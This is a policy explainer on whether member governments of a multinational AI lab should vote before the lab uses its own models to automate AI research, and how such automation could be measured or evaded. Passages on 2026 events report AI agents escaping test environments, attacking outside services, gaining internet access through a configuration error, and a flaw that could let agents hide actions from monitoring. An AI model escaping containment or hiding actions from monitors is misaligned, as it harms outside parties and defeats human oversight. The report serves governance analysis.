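# Government approval for automating AI research at a multinational lab

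## What is the decision, and who takes it today?

A multinational AI lab is an organisation that several governments jointly own and oversee and that develops frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability of their time. The idea borrows from older joint institutions such as CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states fund it and sit on its council, and a director-general runs it between council meetings. A multinational AI lab would likewise have member states that own it, a council in which they vote on its affairs, and a management, made up of the director and staff, that runs it from day to day.

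Governments have reason to consider a multinational lab because training a frontier model takes so much compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems) that few countries can pay for it alone. A government that pays for part of a lab can expect a say in what the lab does, and how much say it has depends on which decisions the governments keep for themselves. One decision they could keep is whether the lab may use its own AI models as researchers to develop the next ones, which no older joint institution has had to decide.

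### Reserved and delegated decisions

A reserved decision requires a vote of the council. Management takes a delegated decision alone, and the council may learn of it afterwards from a report or the accounts, or may never learn of it. Private joint ventures work this way too. The owners sign a list of "reserved matters", which typically includes changing the company's articles, selling the business and borrowing above a set sum, and the directors decide the rest.

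If a decision isn't on the list in the founding agreement, management will normally take it, because the owners hired management to run the organisation. So a government that wants a vote on a decision has to think of it in advance and add it to the list.

A vote is also much stronger than a right to information. A council that receives a report on a programme can question or replace the director or cut next year's budget, but the programme is already running. Voting beforehand lets the council keep it from starting. People call both arrangements "oversight", so a promise of government oversight over a lab may mean only the report.

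### What management would be asking for

Suppose the lab has just finished training its best model. Management proposes to run several thousand copies of it at once on the lab's own machines. Each copy reads the records of earlier experiments, thinks of a change to the lab's training method, writes the code, tests it in a small training run, interprets the result and picks what to try next. The copies share their findings. Human staff set the broad aim (say, a model that handles longer tasks at lower cost) and read summaries. Some weeks later the lab trains its next model with the changes the copies found, and copies of the new model take over the research.

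In automated AI research, AI systems choose, run and interpret the work that produces better AI, and people set only the broad direction or none. This could create a feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI again. That prospect is both the attraction and the worry. Many sources call the loop recursive self-improvement (RSI) when AI systems build their own successors.

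When management starts automating AI research, very little changes that outsiders can see. The lab releases nothing to the public, and it might not buy anything, since it only has to move compute from one use to another. The whole programme is internal use, which means running a model inside the lab before or without any release. It involves none of the typical reserved decisions, such as the budget, a new site or the admission of a new member state. Unless the founding agreement names automated research, a director could begin it as a matter of scheduling.

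Highly autonomous agents raise a similar issue. These AI systems use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human intervention. An agent that spends weeks maintaining the lab's software under its own login may do no AI research, but as with the research programme, staff no longer see each step before it happens.

The proposal is plausible. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington technology policy think tank, cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation of AI research at 2028. It also describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP is more guarded than the letter because it finds empirical support for the claim that companies are getting closer to full automation, but much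 less for any estimate of how much that would speed up progress.

### No such lab is running yet

No multinational frontier lab is in operation as of December 2026. The closest is the planned European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research lab that is to run on public compute and private money. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the initiative with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The founders put the first phase at more than €1 billion, according to the French presidency's press release, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners, including the chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of a German retail group, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to offer 100 million hours a year on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training.

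The 100 million GPU-hours a year equal about 11,400 GPUs running without a break. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already had 100,000 GPUs in a single cluster in 2024. The comparison is rough, because chips differ and AMD and others may add computing time, but it suggests that EFAI would start well below the scale at which companies train their largest models. It is not settled whether EFAI intends to compete at that scale. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a joint lab for frontier AI models, while the founders speak of going beyond large language models to long-term work such as models of the physical world.

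According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the states will form a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal vehicle for EU countries' shared digital projects. The consortium will be the shareholder of the lab, which will be a non-profit European company. The lab will recruit the researchers, choose the projects and divide the compute among them. An advisory committee, in which researchers and entrepreneurs sit in a personal capacity, is to help choose the leadership, the first research directions and the rules for allocating public compute.

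In the terms above, the consortium is closest to a council, and the choice of projects is a delegated decision. A director of EFAI who wanted to give half of the lab's GPU hours to automated research would be choosing a project and dividing compute, which this description leaves to the lab. The seven governments still have time to arrange this differently. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* also reports that the states and the Commission are still working on the consortium while the lab's legal entity is being prepared, and the founders do not expect operations to begin before the second quarter of 2027.

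### Who decides now

Until a multinational lab opens, company managers take this decision. Each large developer has written a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will put in place if it finds them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company tracks AI self-improvement as one of several risks. A staff group, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects.

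A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, contained a pledge to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. It did not need any government's consent to make the pledge or to remove it.

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies decided on their own authority when to pause work. In July, agents running on unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in Time on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety. Training of the most capable models must have resumed by September, because OpenAI stopped it again that month after a research model used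 a configuration error to get limited internet access. Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer.

For 11 days in September, OpenAI suspended internal use of its frontier models as well as training. In a statement that appears in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company wrote that on 1 October it had resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and "internal inference of our frontier models". Inference means running a trained model, which a multinational lab's council might also want to vote on. During the pause, OpenAI sent teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened network security before resuming.

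Outsiders had a limited part in this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened.

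According to these accounts, OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what to repair, how good the repairs had to be and when to resume. The episode is decent evidence that a company's management will sometimes halt its own work after a visible failure, even to the company's disadvantage, but it is poor evidence of what management would do when a programme appears to be going well. Automated research can begin without such a failure, and a manager who sees only good results has no reason to pause.

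### What the law requires for internal use

Disclosure rules require a lab to report what it is doing or how it assesses the danger, while approval rules require it to wait for permission. Existing law on frontier AI consists mostly of disclosure rules, and most of it is tied to public release.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, goes furthest on internal use. It has been in force since January 2026, and its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its controls. The framework must also describe how they review their safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively in-house.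 They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

However, the office cannot refuse anything. A company complies with SB 53 if it assesses the risk of starting the thousands of copies described above, applies whatever safeguards its own framework prescribes, starts the copies, and sends in a summary at the end of the quarter. If it ignores its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only after the fact, and that is a small sum for a company of that size.

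New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same pattern, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, groups SB 53 and RAISE with Illinois's SB 315 as laws with common requirements. Bills before Congress in 2026 included the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, but bills don't bind labs until they pass.

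The EU's AI Act regulates models that companies sell more strictly than models they use only internally. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission, but these duties apply mainly when a provider places a model on the market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before then, as well as models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. According to a recital, a provider's use of its own model for purely internal processes need not count as placing it on the market if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. There is a strong case that the Act does not cover a model used only in-house, but lawyers can dispute how it applies to in-house use of a model already on sale.

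China comes closest to requiring prior approval. A company must go through a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. But the 2023 measures governing such services do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. These measures therefore do not require a lab to get permission before it uses its models to develop their successors, and neither do the rules in California, New York or the EU.

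These rules are for companies, and a multinational lab might be exempt even from some of the disclosure requirements. A lab that is funded by governments and gives its results away may never have $500 million in revenue, which would exempt it from SB 53's heaviest duties. A non-profit research lab in Europe would have an obvious interest in the exemption for scientific research. If the founders set the lab up by treaty, as CERN's founders did, it may well be immune from national courts, and its founding agreement might be the only binding text on the subject. EFAI's founders have instead chosen a company, which would ordinarily have no such immunity.

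### What governments and companies have proposed

OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 does not call for government approval of RSI, although the company considers RSI potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade. It would have Congress require developers to submit the most capable models for evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests such models, would carry out the evaluation. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release the model without penalty. Under a separate scheme for internal use, CAISI-certified assessors would periodically examine progress towards RSI, highly capable internal deployments and the safeguards around them, and report their findings to CAISI.

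OpenAI would therefore give the government information about this decision but no vote on it. This is in tension with its statement, in the same document, that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". OpenAI could answer that lawmakers need reliable measurements before they can decide sensibly, and that CAISI, which it wants Congress to make permanent first, is not ready to act as a gatekeeper. That is a fair argument when a regulator oversees private companies, but it is weaker for a multinational lab, whose government owners could ask their own staff for the measurements.

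IFP reaches a similar position in a different way. It wants the US government to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds, and encourage labs that cross them (IFP's word is "incentivizing") to move compute and staff towards safety work or towards spreading existing AI more widely. Its 23 recommendations include company disclosure, a bigger budget for CAISI, verification technology and export controls, but not a licence for automated research. One of its criteria for choosing policies is to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

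The accord that the White House reached with leading AI companies in September 2026 adds no requirement for government approval either. It is voluntary, and a company that departs from it breaks no law.

Some governments have asked for more than that. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement endorsed by 22 political leaders. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders want mandatory testing before deployment, and they ask UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The statement is not binding and does not set the thresholds, and like most existing law, it ties testing to deployment. The German chancellor and the president of the European Commission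 signed it, but France did not. Finland, Germany, France and the Commission are all founders of EFAI, and they have until about spring 2027 to agree on what its owners will vote on.

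## Where does ordinary use of AI tools end and automated research begin?

If the founders of EFAI, or of any later multinational lab, require a council vote for automated AI research, they will also have to define it. Every frontier lab already uses AI to build AI. Researchers have models write their code, watch their training runs and explain why an experiment failed, and nobody suggests that these uses need a vote by seven governments. At the other extreme, thousands of copies of a model choose their own experiments, and the results go into the next model. Many arrangements fall in between, and a lab can drift from one to the next without anybody noticing.

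_Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_, by the research institute Epoch AI, helps locate the boundary by dividing a frontier AI company's research and development (R&D) into six stages and more than sixty tasks. The stages are deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. A lab can hand most of the building and running to AI and still be using it as an ordinary tool. The lab has automated its research when AI also decides what to work on and analyses the results.

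A rule needs a measure that an inspector can check, and people have suggested or published several. They cover different stages of the work, and a lab with a reason to avoid a vote could get around any of them.

### Share of code written by AI

If a lab's coding tools label the code a model wrote, the lab can measure the model's share from its code repository, which is probably why companies quote this figure so often. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* puts its model Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company's filing for its stock market listing gives a share of more than 90% for September. The figure depends heavily on which code one counts. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*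 already takes a share above 90% from the June essay.

The share of code written by AI mainly measures the building stage. At Anthropic it passed 50% between February 2025 and May 2026, and under a rule with that threshold, the governments would have had to meet because engineers were asking for code and reviewing it. The volume of code isn't a better guide. Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the researchers who studied the company's workforce warn that more code isn't necessarily better code, as NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports.

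A lab could easily stay under a limit on the share of its code written by AI. Staff could edit a few lines of each AI draft and log the result as their own, or the lab could keep the agents' experimental scripts out of the main repository. A lab could also stay under the limit honestly while agents ran its research, because an important change to a training method may take twenty lines of code, while the routine systems around it take millions.

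### Share of research tasks that AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, comes closer to what a council would want to know. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale the index uses, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does the work with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

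Anthropic classified 26% of its AI R&D work as AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or higher, which leaves about two-thirds at AL3. The company found no area of its R&D at AL5.

To get these figures, Anthropic went through internal work records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Rating errors probably don't explain such a steep rise over six months. The level itself is less certain, because AL3 covers "large portions" of a task under close direction and AL4 covers "most" of a task under supervision, and two honest raters could easily disagree about which one fits a given week's work.

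The incentives would also change once a vote depended on the number. Anthropic loses nothing by reporting 26%, and a company selling shares may even gain from looking advanced. Managers at a multinational lab with a 30% limit would prefer to report 29%, and they could get there by having a researcher send the agent a second instruction halfway through a task, which makes the direction look "close". They could also enlarge the total. If AI leads 26 tasks out of 100 and the lab starts counting 40 more meetings, reports and reviews as research tasks, the share falls to about 19% without any change in the work. Outside raters would help prevent this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from other organisations with access comparable to that of its employees, and a council could place its own people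 in the lab in the same way.

A single share also doesn't show which tasks AI leads. A lab where AI leads all the debugging and a lab where AI leads the choice of experiments could both report 26%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly addresses this by sorting the output of the company's coding agents by Epoch's stages. All the categories grew between January and August 2026, and high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. However, OpenAI counted tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. An agent can choose the next experiment in fifty words and then write thousands of lines to run it, so AI could have a large influence on what the lab does even if planning makes up a small share of tokens.

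### Length of task done without help

An agent that can work for a week without help can do a week of good or harmful work before anyone checks it. METR's time horizon measures how long a model can work unaided. It is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic notes in its June essay that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could manage at least 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. So a rule that set the limit at a week of unaided work would already lack a good test.

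On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, up to jobs that would take a skilled person several days. OpenAI used a classifier (an AI system that sorts records into categories) to judge whether tasks in its researchers' sessions with coding agents succeeded and to estimate how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once. That fits OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction, but the system is still some way from a researcher who works alone for days.

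The hours that agents run are an even rougher guide, because an agent that is open all day may have done only an hour of unaided work. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At Anthropic, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as the employees who directed them, but spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

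*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the one good independent test of what agents do when nobody steps in. The researchers took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, money for GPUs and open access to the web. They asked the agent to produce a paper that such a conference would accept, and the original authors then graded the result as reviewers.

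The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with less than half of the model budget spent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one of the two studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software reproduced nearly all the same failures.

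This test is small, newer models have come out since, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the scores are so low that bias is unlikely to explain them. A more serious doubt is whether a lab needs this ability to automate its research. Kirgis and colleagues themselves list studies in which agents beat human experts on tasks with an automatic score, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. A lab could leave the open-ended questions to its staff and have thousands of agents search for whatever raises a score. It would fail Kirgis and colleagues' test but could still have a feedback loop.

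Management could stay under a limit on task length by splitting a month-long project into one-day tasks, with an employee pressing "continue" every morning or a script passing one agent's notes to the next. The limit would also apply to highly autonomous agents that do no AI research, such as the one that maintains the lab's software. A council that worries about unsupervised agents in general may see that as an advantage.

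### Share of compute spent on AI-designed experiments

Compute is scarce in every lab, so the share used to test ideas that an AI system chose is a fair sign of how far AI directs the research. A multinational lab could measure this better than a company does, since its member states pay for the machines. The software that assigns jobs to GPUs already keeps a log, which would only need to also record the person or system that proposed each job.

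No lab has published a figure for its total compute for AI-driven R&D. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence on automated AI R&D as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic has come closest to publishing one, reporting that in one week of July 2026 about 6% of its AI R&D compute, and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven R&D, went to safety work. Anthropic must therefore have a way to tell AI-driven compute from the rest, and a government that owned a lab could ask for the total.

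The word "designed" makes this measure hard to apply. If an agent suggests 500 experiments and a researcher quickly approves the list, the log can truthfully attribute them to the researcher. A lab can also keep the measured share low by counting only the agents' small tests as AI-designed. Suppose a lab has the 100 million GPU-hours a year that EFAI expects, and a vote is required when AI-designed experiments use more than 10%. Agents use 9 million hours on small tests. The lab then puts the winning changes into a training run of 40 million hours, which the director signs off as a human decision. The log shows 9%, though nearly half of the year's compute has gone into designs that agents chose.

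A lab can also move compute to work that a rule doesn't cover. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested dangerous cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% over the next week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. This wasn't improper, but a limit on one model or named programme would probably lead the lab to move its agents to another, so the limit would have to cover the whole lab.

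### Measured speed-up of progress

Governments worry about automated research mainly because it might make AI progress much faster, so it seems natural to measure the speedup directly, either in research labour or in overall progress. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grades AI systems by how much they accelerate AI research labour. But labour is only one input to progress. If agents make researchers five times as productive but the lab has no more GPUs than before, researchers will have to wait for GPUs, and progress will speed up by much less than five times. OpenAI makes the same reservation about its own figures, and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck.

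To measure how much AI speeds up progress, someone has to estimate how fast the lab would have moved without it, which is difficult when other things are changing too. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in August 2026 than in any month since the company began tracking in January 2025, but its compute had also grown a lot. The result also depends on which capabilities are measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates narrow from broad capability, since AI systems might get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the feedback loops are strengthening but can't yet sustain an acceleration by themselves. The lab could report a small speed-up by choosing the slower-moving measure, or a baseline year in which progress was already quick.

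Timing is the main problem for a council that wants to vote before automated research begins. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a gain in capability speeds up research only after a delay, and human review or a shortage of experimental capacity can hold back part of the gain. If the speedup takes months to appear, a council may learn from it that a programme it never approved has been working. Measuring the speedup is useful for deciding whether to renew an approval.

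### The companies' own thresholds

The safety frameworks of the large developers contain thresholds for self-improvement that a multinational lab might be tempted to copy. These thresholds are based mostly on how much a model speeds up research and what kind of worker it could replace.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level when its effect, compared with a 2024 baseline, equals giving every researcher at the company a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI R&D. One sign would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for models whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for models that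 could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. Anthropic has used one threshold for a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher, and a higher one for AI progress fast enough to fit two years of past progress into one.

Thresholds based on whether AI can replace a researcher are hard to apply, as Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 showed. The company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of its autonomy tests were no longer informative because the model scored near the top, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, given its size, its framing and the difficulty of answering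 such questions accurately. It also objected that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it. By the time a model can replace a whole employee, a lab's research may already have been accelerating for a year.

Even if the tests were perfect, the thresholds would not fully match the council's decision, because they mostly describe what a model can do and the council would be voting on what the lab does with it. A very capable model that only answers staff questions may need no vote, while a weaker one that rewrites the lab's training method every night may well need one.

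### Definitions of self-improvement

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The paper opens a series from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. Her second question suits a council better, because a council can leave the definition of "true" self-improvement unsettled as long as it knows whether a particular model, with its tools and its access to the training system, needs a vote.

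*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by whether the improvements of one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. This can happen across a whole organisation of agents, people, automatic tests and machines, so a founding agreement that covered only one program rewriting its own code, as people often imagine it, would miss the likely case. On this view, even impressive research assistance is not yet evidence of a sustained and highly autonomous process, and any claim about autonomy must specify how much people are involved and where. A rule could include that last requirement.

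*The Last AI Built by Humans*, which Duan and colleagues in China posted in September 2026, proposes the most detailed scale, with five levels. It has not been peer reviewed. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people do most of the work at the lower levels. At higher levels, AI systems identify their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and at the top level they improve the way they improve themselves.

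The ladder describes autonomy well but is a poor guide to danger. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper about software skills for robots, places its own system on the first three levels, although the AI model in that system never changes. Live Science also cites A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran four rounds of training experiments on a mid-sized language model and used the results to change how it approached the next round, with modest gains. If the council voted on everything from the third level up, it would vote on a lot of harmless robotics.

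A claim to have reached a level also needs proof. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) grades strength of evidence separately from autonomy. Its four grades run from a gain that lasts for one task to a verified gain in the process that produces the improvements. A robot that grasps cups better after practice has gained a skill. To reach the top grade, researchers would have to show that the robot had become better at learning to grasp, compared with a robot that started equal and kept the old way of learning. An AI lab would need the same kind of comparison to show that its systems were improving the process that improves them, and few labs would run one unless their owners insisted.

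Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that it was "nonsense" to think AI would start generating better and better AIs by itself, since that would also take better hardware and exhaustive real-world testing. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford thinks the paper describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans. If she is right, a council that waits for a clear transition before acting will act too late.

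### Three uses at one lab

An invented lab shows how far the measures disagree. It runs three programmes on the same model:

- **A coding assistant.** Researchers ask for each piece of code, read it and merge it. The model writes 90% of the lab's new code this way.
- **Overnight agents.** Each evening a researcher leaves a plan of 60 training runs. Agents start the runs, restart the ones that crash and have a table of results ready by morning.
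- **Recipe agents.** Agents read past results, pick changes to the training recipe of the next model, test each change in a one-hour run and add the ones that pass an automatic check. No person looks at individual changes.

| Measure | Coding assistant | Overnight agents | Recipe agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the lab's new code | 90% | About 1% | Under 1% |
| Level on the automation scale | AL3 | AL4 | AL5, or AL4 if a person signs off |
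| Time without help | Minutes | 12 hours | One hour per test, weeks as a chain |
| Compute on AI-designed experiments | None | None | 8% |
| Speed-up | Shows in staff output within months | Shows in staff output within months | Unknown until the next model is ready |

A limit on code share would send the coding assistant to the council but not the recipe agents. A limit of ten hours without help would cover the overnight agents, which only do what a person told them to do, and might miss the recipe agents if the lab counts each test as a separate task. The recipe agents rate AL5 on the automation scale, but a single signature at the end of the month would lower their rating to AL4, the same as the overnight agents. Only the compute measure singles out the recipe agents, and a limit of 10% would still let them through.

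The three uses differ most clearly in what the lab permits an AI system to do. Anthropic's June essay compares this to an engineer's career. An engineer first carries out tasks that others specify, then designs the approach to a given goal, and finally decides which problems are worth working on. The coding assistant and the overnight agents are both at the first step, though the assistant works for minutes and the agents work all night. The recipe agents are at least at the second step. OpenAI describes its own position in similar terms, with people still setting the research priorities, judging which ideas to pursue, and deciding whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

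A founding agreement could therefore require a vote before the lab lets an AI system start an experiment that no person chose, or lets a change enter the next model's training before a person has approved it. An inspector can check for both in the lab's access controls and logs, without estimating a percentage or a counterfactual. Management would still decide on the coding assistant and the overnight agents, but the recipe agents would need a vote under either condition.

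Management could also get around this by having people approve work they haven't read. A researcher who approves 300 changes in an eight-hour day has a little over a minute and a half for each. That pressure already exists. One Anthropic engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", and human code review has become a bottleneck at the company. The permissions would therefore need an accompanying measure, such as the number of changes each person approves in a day or the amount of compute used for experiments that an AI system first suggested.

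They would also have to cover the wording of the plans people give agents. In January the plan for the overnight agents might list 60 exact settings. In March it might be to find the best learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training, and by June to make the next model better at long tasks. The lab has bought nothing and given no agent a new login, and the share of code that AI writes has hardly changed, but the agents now choose the experiments.

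## Could automated research speed up faster than governments can respond?

A vote before the recipe agents start gives the member states one chance to decide. After that, they depend on reports and on the next council meeting, which might be six months away. That wait is tolerable at today's pace of progress, but if automated research speeds itself up, the system that delegates discuss in July may be very different from the one they approved in January.

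### How the loop runs

AI improves when developers use more compute or write better software. Software here means everything except the hardware, including training methods, data, and the tools around a model. A lab can improve its software on the machines it already has, so a feedback loop can run without buying more hardware. If the lab's AI agents find a change that halves the compute needed to run one copy of the model, the same GPUs can run twice as many copies, which do up to twice as much research. The next improvement then arrives sooner, unless it is so much harder to find that the extra copies can't make up for it.

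A lab could run many copies of an AI researcher from the first day, because training a frontier model takes far more compute than running it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that the machines that train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. The copies may be inefficient researchers at first. If each needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Better software would then reduce the thinking time needed.

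The report illustrates the loop with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling, which Forethought calls a fizzle. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take two months, then a month and a half, then about five weeks, and their number grows without limit as the eighth month ends. This is an extreme version of an intelligence explosion, a period in which the loop compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

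AI could also design better chips and, with robots, build more of them. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself if people did nothing to slow it. Their estimates are about 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. They call the paper a rough research note, and the percentages are guesses. The two loops they consider most likely to accelerate depend on chip companies and factories, where governments would notice the spending. The software loop is the least likely to accelerate, but management could run it entirely inside the lab.

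### A model with one number

Whether the software loop speeds up or slows down depends on what economists call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. An improvement in a model's capabilities also counts as a doubling if it adds as much research output as doubling efficiency would.

If software doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research effort, each software doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, each software doubling also doubles the workforce, so the work goes twice as fast and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much work and takes 0.89 times as long. With r = 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much work and takes 1.19 times as long. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same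 time.

Forethought estimates that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guesses that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes two months and r = 1.2, the first four doublings last 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4 months. Three are complete when the council meets after six months, and the fourth is almost half done. If r = 0.8, they last 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.4 months, and two are complete when the council meets.

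| r | Doublings complete after 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 9 | 34 |

With r = 1.2, the doublings become infinitely fast a little after month 18. No real system can do that, so the model must fail before then, and the figure of 34 is not a forecast.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a rough idea of how much a doubling of software efficiency matters. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. The best score has recently risen by 14 or 15 points a year, so three doublings by the council's first meeting would amount to about a year of progress at that pace. Nine doublings within twelve months would amount to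 almost three years of progress. With r = 0.8, the council would see only about fifteen months of progress in a year.

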